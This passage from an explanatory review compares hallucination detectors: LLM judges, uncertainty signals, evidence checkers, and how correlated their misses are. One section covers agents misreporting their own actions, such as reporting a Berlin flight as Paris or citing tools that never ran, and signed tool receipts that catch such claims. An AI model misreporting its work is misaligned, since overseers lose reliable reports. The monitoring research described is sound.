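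For the first two types of error, the judges had to rely on what they remembered. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, using a test called HaluCheck. They altered details in half of a set of Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. In one altered text, Samsung's television service runs on webOS. A judge with no documents can catch that only if it knows that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen. Fourteen models read the passages and could answer "uncertain" for half a mark. On the English passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% and GPT-5.4 scored 71%. Several smaller models scored below 60%, little better than the 50% for always answering "uncertain". None of these is the latest model from its developer.

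Qiu and colleagues also had the models write descriptions of people, places and things in Chinese, and measured the descriptions' accuracy with FActScore. Models that wrote more accurate descriptions were also better at locating the altered words in Chinese passages (correlation 0.83). That task is finding the exact words, not deciding whether a passage contains an error, and more capable models may simply be better at both writing and locating. Still, the result fits the idea that a judge without documents recognises errors mainly about things it knows. Such a judge will probably miss an error if it has learned the same misconception as the model it checks.

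Web search improved the results of five Qwen3 models, generally by more than longer reasoning did. But Qiu and colleagues report that weaker models with search may still do worse than the best models without it, because the weaker models make poor use of what they find.

Even the strongest models with web search often disagree about real claims. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave five of them 1,000 claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform whose chief executive is the first author. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had to choose from "true", "mostly true", "mixed", "mostly false" and "false". All five returned a usable verdict on 997 claims:

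| Largest gap between two verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---:|
| None, all five agreed | 37% |
| One step, such as "true" and "mostly true" | 40% |
| Two steps | 12% |
| Three steps | 8% |
| Four steps, "true" and "false" | 3% |

The models disagreed on 63% of claims, but most of those disagreements were by a single step, and people also differ over where "mostly true" begins. More worrying, the verdicts were at least two steps apart on 23% of all claims and 30% of health claims. Nobody had established which verdicts were correct, so the study measures disagreement, not accuracy. The models also did their own searches, so some may have disagreed because they read different pages. The 67% reported in the press comes from the May 2026 version of *Beyond Benchmarks*, which used other models and a four-point scale, so the two figures don't show a trend.

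The models' confidence was more useful here than in the study by Liu and colleagues, at least when the five models were taken together. On the 451 claims where every model rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, verdicts differed by two or more steps only 3% of the time. An operator with a single judge doesn't have this signal, and several judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

The quality of the evidence seems to matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already assessed. They concluded that models need evidence selected for them, even when the models can reason at length and search the web. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence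 Can Help* reports that chatbots checking such claims cited PolitiFact more often than any other source. Finding a published verdict is easier than working one out, and most of what a company's assistant tells its customers has no published verdict.

### An agent's claims about its own actions

When an AI agent reports that it found three emails from Alice, the evidence is the record of what the agent did, since no web page can confirm or refute the claim. Qiu and colleagues give judges an example in which a user asks for a flight from London to Paris. The agent searches for flights from London to Berlin, finds one, and reports it as a flight to Paris. The flight number and price are correct, and the error is visible only in the agent's search request.

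LLM judges are poor at detecting errors in records of agents' work. Qiu and colleagues planted errors in such records and asked the same 14 models whether each record contained one. The best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, and many of the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A more direct method is to have software keep a record that the agent's model can't alter. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, March 2026) proposes a system for this. When the model requests a tool, such as an email search, the surrounding program runs it and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the number of results, key facts such as the senders' names, and the time. The program signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't forge one. The model must then label each claim in its report by source, such as a tool's output or its own inference,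 and cite the receipt. The program checks each claim against the receipt it cites and flags mismatches, such as a report of five emails when the receipt records three.

Basu tested this on 1,200 agent reports with planted errors and 600 without, in four languages. The table gives the share of errors detected, alongside the results of asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences.

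| Planted error | Receipts | Asking twice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refers to a tool that never ran | 94.2% | 38% |
| Reports that a search found nothing when it found something | 91.3% | 35% |
| Misstates a fact from the tool's output | 89.1% | 41% |
| Misstates the number of results | 87.6% | 52% |
| Presents an inference as something the tool returned | 82.3% | 55% |
| Cites a web page that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% |

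Receipts raised false alarms on 4% of the sound reports, compared with 12% for asking twice, and added about 12 milliseconds per report. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates, which is 87%. The system also missed about 6% of references to tools that never ran, which is odd because checking for a missing receipt should catch all of them. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

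Detection was weaker where the receipts contained less of the answer. The system relies partly on the model to label its own claims accurately as inferences or observations. It may have to reopen a cited web page to check it, which can fail if the page has changed. The flight to Berlin would also be hard to catch, because the receipt stores the agent's search request only as a hash, a fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original text. An operator should therefore also keep the request itself.

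Like the outdated help page, a receipt can also be wrong, because it records whatever the tool returned. If the email search is faulty and finds only three of Alice's five emails, a report that there are three will match the receipt.

Basu's system can check for only some omissions. The agent that could not find the May invoices reported only that April and June balance, and both statements would match their receipts. If the agent had tried to open the May file, the attempt would have left a receipt, and Basu's system can look for receipts that a report never mentions. If it never tried, there would be no receipt, and the operator would have to compare the report with the original request to notice that May was missing.

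## Running both kinds of detector on the same answers

Scores from separate tests can't show whether two detectors miss the same errors. A semantic entropy score on trivia and a HallDetect score on news summaries come from different models' answers, and often from different definitions of an error. To compare two detectors directly, an operator can take these steps:

1. Collect answers from one model, and save whatever the detectors need, such as word probabilities, activations or extra samples.
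2. Have people, or a judge that holds the correct answers, label each answer as false or sound.
3. Run both detectors on every answer without giving them the labels.
4. Count how often both detectors were right, only one was, or neither was.

Suppose the operator of the invented assistant tests an uncertainty detector and an evidence checker on 30 answers that labellers judged false and 70 they judged sound. A detector is right when it flags a false answer or passes a sound one.

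| | False answers | Sound answers | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both right | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Only the uncertainty detector right | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the evidence checker right | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The uncertainty detector classifies 75 answers correctly and the evidence checker 70. The three false answers in the "both wrong" row are joint misses, meaning errors that every detector in use passes, so they would reach customers. Both detectors flag the seven sound answers in that row, so customers would lose those good answers.

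### The UniFact test

Su and colleagues followed much the same procedure on a larger scale, in a test framework called UniFact. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, answered 500 randomly chosen questions from each of six question sets, which came from five public collections. Three sets mostly test single facts, and the other three require the model to connect or compare facts, as in "Which band formed first, Awolnation or Foo Fighters?" Random selection is an advantage over FaithBench, whose selection rule removed many of the errors that all its detectors missed.

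A third model, Qwen-2.5-32B, labelled the answers. It had the reference answer and supporting passages, so it only had to compare texts. Four undergraduates then checked its labels on 1,602 answers, excluding refusals. They agreed with 97.4% of the 890 "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of the 712 others, so they disagreed with about 30 in total. That is reassuring, although people may accept an existing label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Qwen's instructions were also to treat content that the passages don't support as an error, so it could label a correct answer a "hallucination" because of a true extra detail.

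The test included 13 internal-signal detectors, among them length-normalised entropy, semantic entropy, four versions of SelfCheckGPT and two classifiers that take activations as input. The four fact verifiers searched Wikipedia and retrieved the top three passages, each about 100 words. Two verifiers used Qwen-2.5-32B to rate the answer against the passages. The other two used BERT, a small, older language model that the researchers had trained on answers labelled by the judge. Within each pair, one verifier searched with the question alone and the other with the question and the answer.

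Neither kind of detector won consistently. The table gives the AUC of the best detector of each kind on each set.

| Question set | Llama: internal signals | Llama: fact verifiers | Qwen: internal signals | Qwen: fact verifiers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, linked facts | **0.70** | 0.65 | **0.72** | 0.59 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparisons | 0.76 | **0.78** | **0.74** | 0.64 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons | **0.75** | 0.74 | 0.73 | **0.77** |
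| NQ-Open | **0.76** | 0.75 | 0.70 | **0.75** |
| PopQA | 0.80 | **0.83** | **0.81** | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | **0.77** | 0.74 | 0.74 | **0.81** |

The best internal-signal score is higher than the best fact-verifier score in seven of the twelve comparisons, but it was picked from 13 scores, compared with four for the verifiers. The winning internal scores also come from five different detectors, and an operator has to choose one before seeing the results. Averaged over all twelve comparisons, the best internal-signal detector (length-normalised entropy) and the best fact verifier (the BERT verifier that searched with the answer) both scored 0.69.

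Internal signals were also less predictable. Of their 156 scores, 26 were below 0.5, compared with two of the fact verifiers' 48. One detector, PTrue, uses the model's word probabilities to estimate how likely its answer is to be true. On PopQA, PTrue's AUC was 0.62 for Qwen but 0.29 for Llama, so an operator who tested it on Qwen and then switched to Llama would have had a detector that usually rated correct answers as more suspect than false ones.

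The fact verifiers' results depend heavily on the set-up. They did badly on questions that link several facts, for which three short passages are not much evidence. Su and colleagues write that adding the answer to the search helped consistently, but it raised the AUC in only 15 of 24 comparisons, mostly for the verifiers that used Qwen. The verifiers may also repeat the judge's habitual mistakes and be marked correct for them, because the BERT verifiers learned from the judge's labels and the other two used the same model as the judge, with similar instructions.

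### Three measures of overlap

Su and colleagues also compared the detectors' verdicts answer by answer. For two detectors $A$ and $B$, let $C_A$ and $C_B$ be the sets of answers that each classifies correctly, $W_A$ and $W_B$ the sets that each misclassifies, and $S$ the set of all answers.

The first measure is the disagreement rate, the share of answers that exactly one detector gets right:

$$D = \frac{|C_A \cap W_B| + |W_A \cap C_B|}{|S|}$$

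In the invented test, this is (20 + 15)/100 = 0.35.

The second is the synergy gain. It imagines a perfect referee who always sides with the detector that is right, and measures how much more accurate the pair would then be than its better member:

$$G = \frac{\min(|W_A|, |W_B|) - |W_A \cap W_B|}{|S|}$$

The better detector is wrong about 25 of the 100 answers. A referee that always picked the correct verdict when the detectors disagreed would be wrong only about the 10 that both get wrong, so accuracy would rise by 0.15. No such referee exists, so 0.15 is the most that choosing between the two verdicts could add.

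The third is the error correction rate, which is how often one detector is right when the other is wrong, averaged over both directions:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|C_A \cap W_B|}{|W_B|} + \frac{|C_B \cap W_A|}{|W_A|}\right)$$

The uncertainty detector is right about 20 of the 30 answers that the evidence checker gets wrong, and the evidence checker is right about 15 of the 25 that the uncertainty detector gets wrong. The average of these two fractions is 0.63.

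Su and colleagues computed the measures for every pair of detectors and averaged the results:

| Pairs | Disagreement | Synergy gain | Correction rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two internal-signal detectors | 0.315 | 0.118 | 0.503 |
| Two fact verifiers | 0.379 | 0.102 | 0.496 |
| One of each | 0.428 | 0.144 | 0.634 |

Mixed pairs score highest on all three. When one detector in a mixed pair is wrong, the other is right 63% of the time, compared with about 50% when both detectors are the same kind. Su and colleagues conclude that the two kinds fail in largely different ways. Consistent with this, simple combinations of the two usually had higher AUCs than either alone.

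### How much of the disagreement is chance

Weak detectors disagree often even when nothing connects their mistakes. If two detectors are each right about 65% of answers and their errors are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on

$$2 \times 0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.455$$

of the answers. That is more than the 0.428 for mixed pairs. The correction rate has a similar baseline. If errors are unrelated, a detector is right as often on the other's mistakes as on any other answers, so the correction rate is just the average accuracy of the two. A rate of 0.634 is what two unrelated detectors with 63% accuracy would produce. UniFact's published results give AUCs for the individual detectors and not accuracies, so the right baseline isn't available directly.

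The three averages do allow a rough estimate of it. Let $w$ be the share of answers that both detectors get wrong. The better detector's error rate is then $G + w$, and the weaker one's is $D - G + w$. Substituting these into the formula for the correction rate gives

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{G}{G+w} + \frac{D-G}{D-G+w}\right),$$

which leaves $w$ as the only unknown. In the invented test, the solution is the 10% in the "both wrong" row. Treating each row of UniFact's averages as if it described one typical pair gives these estimates:

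| Pairs | Error rates | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were unrelated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two internal-signal detectors | 27% and 35% | 15% | 9% |
| Two fact verifiers | 27% and 45% | 17% | 12% |
| One of each | 26% and 40% | 11% | 10% |

Detectors of the same kind seem to share considerably more errors than expected by chance, while errors in mixed pairs look almost unrelated. This supports adding a detector of the other kind, but it doesn't mean that one kind is right wherever the other is wrong. Both detectors in a mixed pair are still wrong on about one answer in nine, slightly more than expected by chance.

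Part of the contrast comes from which detectors were tested. The four versions of SelfCheckGPT are close relatives, and so are the two detectors based on length-normalised word probabilities. The fact verifiers form only six pairs, and in two of those the detectors differ only in what they search for. Detectors this similar are likely to fail on the same answers. An operator choosing two internal-signal detectors would presumably avoid near-duplicates, and might then find less difference between a same-kind pair and a mixed one.

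Thresholds are a more serious problem. A program that flags every answer and one that flags none would score high on all three measures, though neither detects anything. On the 100 invented answers, the first is right about all 30 false ones and the second about all 70 sound ones. They always disagree and one of them is always right, so the disagreement rate and the correction rate are both 1, the highest possible. The synergy gain is 0.30, twice that of the real detectors in the example. A milder form of this effect occurs whenever a strict detector is paired with a lenient one, because the strict one mostly makes mistakes on sound answers and the lenient one on false answers. Su and colleagues do not state the thresholds they used to turn scores into verdicts for these measures, so it is hard to know how much this effect contributed to their results.

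The measures also mix misses with false alarms. In the invented test, both detectors are wrong about three false answers and seven sound ones. Suppose instead that all ten of those answers were false, and that both detectors were right about 13 false answers and 42 sound ones. The "All" column and all three measures would stay the same, but the joint misses would rise from three to ten of the 30 false answers. UniFact's averages therefore can't show how many false answers get past both detectors.

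The mix of answers matters for the same reason. The judge labelled 56% of the 1,602 checked answers as hallucinations, whereas 5% of the invented assistant's answers are false. At 5%, nearly every answer in these measures would be correct, so they would mostly show whether the detectors raise the same false alarms. The operator needs separate counts for false answers, at the thresholds the system will use.

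### Why each kind fails

Su and colleagues also examined individual mistakes and found that the fact verifiers' errors usually began with the search. Asked who plays Cindy Lou Who in *The Grinch*, the model correctly answered Taylor Momsen. A search using only the question found no passage about Momsen, and the verifier flagged the answer. When the search also included the answer, it found a passage that named Momsen in the role, and the verifier accepted the answer.

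The opposite happened in the second case. The model claimed that Michel Legrand and Al Burton composed the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.*, but Barry De Vorzon composed it. The first search found nothing about the composer, yet the verifier passed the answer. A search that included the answer found a passage crediting De Vorzon, even though the answer named the wrong people. The spelling may have helped, since this kind of search depends on matching words, and the question had "SWAT" while the answer had "S.W.A.T."

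The verifier's instructions were to count anything the passages don't mention as a hallucination. It had no relevant passages, so it should have flagged both answers, but it flagged only the true one. An operator therefore can't rely on such an instruction to make a verifier flag answers when it has no evidence, and may do better to have the program detect when the search finds nothing useful.

Uncertainty about wording caused the internal-signal detectors to flag some correct answers. They handled "There are 50 states in the United States" correctly. But they flagged a correct answer that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, because the model went on to explain that Dave Grohl started the band in 1994 after Nirvana broke up, and there are many ways to phrase that explanation. They also flagged a correct answer that John Ford directed *Stagecoach*, which the model followed with praise for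 the film.

These cases fit the idea that the two kinds of detector have different weaknesses. A search that fails to find Taylor Momsen has no obvious connection with the number of ways to describe a band's history. But the internal signals fail here only by raising false alarms. None of the examples is a confident false answer, which Su and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that internal signals often miss. If Llama had repeated the names Legrand and Burton in every sample, an uncertainty detector would have accepted the answer, as did the verifier whose search had failed.

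### Agreement and disagreement among evidence checkers

Detectors that use the same kind of information can still disagree widely. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of automatic hallucination measure on four datasets, two of which used answers from 37 language models. Some measures count words shared with a source, others compare meanings, and others use a trained classifier or a language model as a judge. Correlations between their scores were mostly weak. One measure, a pretrained model that checks consistency, was negatively correlated with the language-model judge on one group of datasets.

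Weak correlations may mean that the measures detect different errors, but measures that barely work also correlate weakly. The second explanation clearly applies in some of these cases. Critic, a classifier trained on conversations, had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.83 on three sets of dialogue responses from the BEGIN benchmark. On two sets from HaluEval, it scored 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

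High agreement can be just as misleading. On two of the BEGIN sets, the consistency measure and another that compares a response's meaning with its source were right about the same responses more than 80% of the time. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that both measures had flagged almost every response. Of 2,950 responses in the first set, the consistency measure flagged 2,949 and the other flagged 2,947. In the second set, each flagged 3,804 of 3,805.

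About 83% of the responses in the first set were unfaithful, so two programs that flag everything will both be right about the same 83%. The language-model judge passed 791 responses and was also right about 83% of the set, so by accuracy alone it looked no better than a rule that flags everything. Kulkarni and colleagues call this kind of success a "mirage". They had set each threshold to give the best F1 score on the data, and for these two measures that meant flagging nearly everything. Counting false and sound answers separately shows the problem, because a detector that flags everything misses no false answers but wrongly flags every sound one.

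Better checkers also flag different things. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five evidence checkers on 14 sets of claims that people had compared with documents. The two best were GPT-4-Turbo, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.2%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller model built for this task, with 77.4%. They would look nearly equal on a leaderboard. But of the claims that at least one of them flagged, both flagged fewer than 50% on five of the 14 sets and fewer than 65% on nine.

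Overlap was lowest where few claims were unsupported, probably in large part because of false alarms. Suppose the invented assistant has two detectors that each catch 80% of its 500 false answers and wrongly flag 10% of its 9,500 sound ones, and that the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. Both would flag 415 answers, and at least one would flag 2,285, an overlap of only 18%. On the false answers alone, the overlap would be 67%, so the detectors would mostly catch the same errors even though their differing false alarms make the overall overlap low.

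On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, the two checkers had almost the same balanced accuracy but opposite weaknesses:

| Checker | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 47% | 32% | 61% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 33% | 47% | 60% |

Such differences also distort estimates of how often a system is wrong. For one model that summarised conversations, people found 19% of its sentences unsupported. GPT-4-Turbo flagged 6% and another checker, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, flagged 31%, although the two had equal balanced accuracy on that dataset. The gap was wider for whole summaries, since one unsupported sentence is enough to make a summary wrong. People found an error in 49% of the summaries, GPT-4-Turbo in 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa in 79%. Neither checker is therefore a good substitute for human labels in the second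 step of the procedure.

Checkers that often disagree may still share a weakness. Godbole and Jia found that all five checkers tended to pass unsupported claims that shared many two-word sequences with the document, and to flag supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. For summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. For example, if a help page says customers can return unopened laptops within 14 days, an assistant could reverse the policy by changing "unopened" to "opened". If one evidence checker passes that sentence because its wording closely matches the page, a second may well do the same.

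### Matching detectors to the causes of errors

The overlap between two detectors should also depend on what kinds of errors the model makes. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, divide errors into four groups and suggest which detectors suit each:

| Cause | What happens | Suitable detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model has no settled answer | Uncertainty detectors and probes, or evidence if available |
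| Wrong knowledge | The model has settled on a false answer | Evidence checkers |
| Context distraction | The model has the knowledge, but part of the prompt leads it to another answer | Removing words from the prompt, or probes when the distraction affects several steps of reasoning |
| Unstable inference | The model has the knowledge, but its reasoning varies between attempts | Uncertainty detectors and probes |

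In one example of context distraction, the model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model links Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton, and that this outweighed the condition about the All-Stars.

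Their own detector looks for this kind of mistake. It removes the phrase that most affects the model's preference between two candidate answers, then measures how the remaining phrases affect that preference. A model that was wrong may switch to the right answer once a phrase like "Warner Bros. Records" is removed, whereas a model that was right tends to become unsure without the phrase it relied on. A classifier learns to distinguish these two patterns.

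Tong and colleagues compared this method with others on answers by Llama-3.1-8B. In ScientistQA the model has to choose between two scientists, GSM8K consists of mathematics problems, and DROP consists of questions about a passage. The table gives AUCs.

| Detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Removing phrases | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
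| Evidence checker, given the answer | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Evidence checker, given the answer and an alternative | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The evidence checker was nearly perfect on ScientistQA when it had both scientists' full profiles and could compare the support for each candidate. It was close to chance on GSM8K, which is unsurprising, since looking up facts doesn't show whether a new calculation is correct. The last row is less relevant to an operator, who rarely has a ready-made alternative to compare with a customer's answer.

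To estimate the mix of causes, Tong and colleagues tested whether the model could answer without the distracting material, then repeated the original prompt six times. If the model could answer in the simpler test but failed at least five of the six repeats, they labelled the error context distraction. If it failed two to four, they labelled it unstable inference. If the model clearly preferred a wrong answer in the simpler test, they labelled the error wrong knowledge, and if its preference was unclear, they labelled it a knowledge deficit. They present these labels as descriptions of behaviour, not proof of the underlying cause, and warn that the percentages are not strictly comparable between datasets.

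The theory fits some of the results. Context distractions made up 35% of the errors on ScientistQA, where the phrase-removal method had an AUC of 0.79. On a subset where the model had the relevant knowledge, their share rose to 57% and the AUC to 0.91. The theory fits comparisons between datasets less well. Wrong knowledge accounted for 48% of the errors on TriviaQA, so evidence checkers should do better than uncertainty methods there, but the ordinary evidence checker scored below SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT also did far better on GSM8K than on ScientistQA, even though knowledge deficits and unstable inference together made up a smaller share of the errors on GSM8K (41%, compared with 58% on ScientistQA).

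A more direct test would report each detector's miss rate for each cause, but Tong and colleagues give only AUCs for whole datasets. Their results suggest that an evidence checker's success depends at least as much on having a document that settles the question as on why the model went wrong. An operator can still usefully divide the false-answer column of the comparison table by the four causes, because two detectors that complement each other on one mix of errors may not do so on another. Combining SelfCheckGPT with the phrase-removal method raised the AUC on GSM8K from 0.78 for the better of the two to 0.82, but brought no improvement on ScientistQA.

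## Estimating how many errors pass both detectors

Suppose the operator of the invented assistant has tested both detectors on false answers alone. Of the 500 false answers a day, the uncertainty detector misses 20%, or 100, and the evidence checker misses 30%, or 150. A false answer reaches customers only if both detectors miss it, so anywhere from 0 to 100 could get through each day. The number depends on the error correlation, which measures how much the detectors tend to miss the same answers. Researchers have measured this correlation for pairs and panels of language models, but this operator combines an uncertainty detector with an evidence checker.

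### The joint miss rate

Take a false answer at random. Let $A$ be 1 if the uncertainty detector misses it and 0 if not, and define $B$ the same way for the evidence checker. The averages of $A$ and $B$ are the two miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $AB$ is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. By definition, the covariance of $A$ and $B$ is the average of $AB$ minus $p_1p_2$, and the correlation $r$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rearranging gives:

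$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The term $p_1p_2$ is the joint miss rate if the detectors' errors are independent, and the remaining term accounts for correlation. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$, because any answer that both detectors miss is one the better detector misses. It also can't be lower than $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, so if each detector misses 60% of false answers, at least 20% of false answers pass both.

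In the example, $p_1p_2$ is 0.06 and the square root is 0.183. A correlation of 0.36 therefore gives a joint miss rate of 0.06 + 0.36 × 0.183, or 12.6%, which is 63 answers a day.

| 500 false answers | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.36 | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both detectors miss | 30 | 63 | 100 |
| Only the uncertainty detector misses | 70 | 37 | 0 |
| Only the evidence checker misses | 120 | 87 | 50 |
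| Both detectors catch | 280 | 313 | 350 |

The correlation of 0.36 is only an illustration. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) reports it for probes on pairs of models from the same family. But the table shows how much an operator's estimate can depend on the correlation. When the uncertainty detector misses a wrong answer, the evidence checker catches it 70% of the time if errors are unrelated, 37% of the time at a correlation of 0.36, and never in the worst case.

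As detectors improve, assuming that their errors are unrelated becomes more misleading in relative terms. If the two detectors missed 5% and 10% of the 500 false answers, two or three would pass both with unrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.36, 14 would pass both, more than five times as many, and in the worst case 25 would.

Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs of detectors, because the largest possible correlation depends on the miss rates. If the uncertainty detector misses 20% of errors and the evidence checker misses 30%, the maximum is 0.76, reached when the evidence checker misses every error that the uncertainty detector misses. If the miss rates are 5% and 30%, the maximum is 0.35. A correlation of 0.35 would therefore be moderate for the first pair and the worst possible for the second.

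The formula is useful for making rough estimates with a correlation measured elsewhere and for comparing possible improvements. It can't replace a test, because computing $r$ for a pair of detectors requires first counting their joint misses.

### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets. Some claims were short facts, while others concerned a passage or a film review. Each model judged every claim twice, once through the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and once through a linear probe on its activations. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both accepted a false claim, which they call false agreement. This is the joint miss rate when the two models serve as detectors.

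At their ordinary threshold, both text outputs in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims, largely because the models answered yes too often. To correct for this, the researchers set each model's text output to accept as many claims as its probe did. The table splits the corrected rates into the two parts of the formula.

| | If errors were unrelated | Added by correlation | Both accept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
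| Text outputs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The two models' probes shared fewer errors than their text outputs did because the probes were more accurate. The probes' mistakes were no more independent, with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for text outputs. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples, while the text outputs had no training for the task. Probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA but did slightly worse than text outputs on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

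Two probes disagreed on only 43% of the mistakes made by the more accurate one. Both probes made the other 57%, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed those mistakes.

Pairing models from different developers, a common precaution, lowered the average correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic regression probes, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That comparison slightly disadvantages mixed pairs, because two of the five families each had only one model, which was less accurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those two models, false agreement between logistic regression probes was 8.4% for both types of pair.

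The formula shows why the benefit is small. In the running example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the joint misses from 63 to 54. Lowering the evidence checker's miss rate from 30% to 20%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 49. Using models from different developers is still worthwhile if it doesn't reduce accuracy. But false agreement in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator would learn much more by testing the actual pair than by looking up who made each model.

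### A lower bound that needs no labels

Counting the false claims that both detectors miss requires someone to establish which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without this step, using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them. If two models each do this, they must have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is.

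In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so the joint miss rate is 10%. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim. A person without labels can tell that the joint miss rate is at least 6%, because one of the two claims in each of those 6 pairs must be false.

In the other 4 pairs, the models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". They are wrong, but their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right. Someone who doesn't know which number is larger can't tell these cases apart. The method therefore can't give a useful upper limit on the joint miss rate. Without labels, the highest possible joint miss rate is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which includes all the times they correctly agree.

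The share of errors the method finds depends on how consistent the detectors are. With text outputs, corrected for saying yes too readily, it found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, it found 5% to 77%. The 5% was on BoolQ, where both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in 73% of the shared errors. Training a detector to be consistent can therefore bring the lower bound close to zero while many errors remain.

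The method seems hard to apply to the invented assistant. Suppose the operator pairs "Customers have 30 days to return a laptop" with "Customers do not have 30 days to return a laptop". If both detectors rely on the outdated help page, they will accept the first claim and reject the second, and the method will miss the error. The method doesn't work with semantic entropy, which scores the model's uncertainty about a question and so would give both claims the same score.

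Another problem is that 95% of the assistant's answers are true, so in most pairs the false claim would be the opposite that the operator wrote rather than something the assistant told a customer. The resulting bound would mostly describe how the detectors handle artificial errors. The operator also has to write the opposites correctly, because a pair with two true claims would count as a shared error when there is none.

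Gorbett and colleagues had more success identifying which jointly accepted claims were likely to be false. They ranked these claims by the score of the less confident probe. Among the tenth of claims closest to the threshold, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all claims that both probes accepted. The ranking needs no labels beyond those the probes need. A classifier trained on labelled shared errors reached an AUC of 0.82 within a dataset but only about 0.64 on datasets it had not seen. An operator with time to check a few accepted claims could start with those that only just passed.

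### Nine judges and about two votes

Some operators use several LLM judges in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Kohli (May 2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models as judges, from seven developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's label as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the sentence pairs, and the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391.

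Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it is:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

An average of these nine votes is about as noisy as an average of 2.18 uncorrelated votes. The formula would give 9 if the correlation were 0, and 1 if it were 1. Adding more judges with the same correlation would help little, because the formula approaches a limit of 1/0.391, or about 2.6. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) later ran 32 judges on three tasks of this kind and found them equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 uncorrelated votes.

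All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. An operator who treated unanimous verdicts as near-certain would therefore be wrong on about one in eleven. If equally accurate judges had made their errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Agreement was still informative, since the majority vote was right on only 63% of the items where the judges disagreed.

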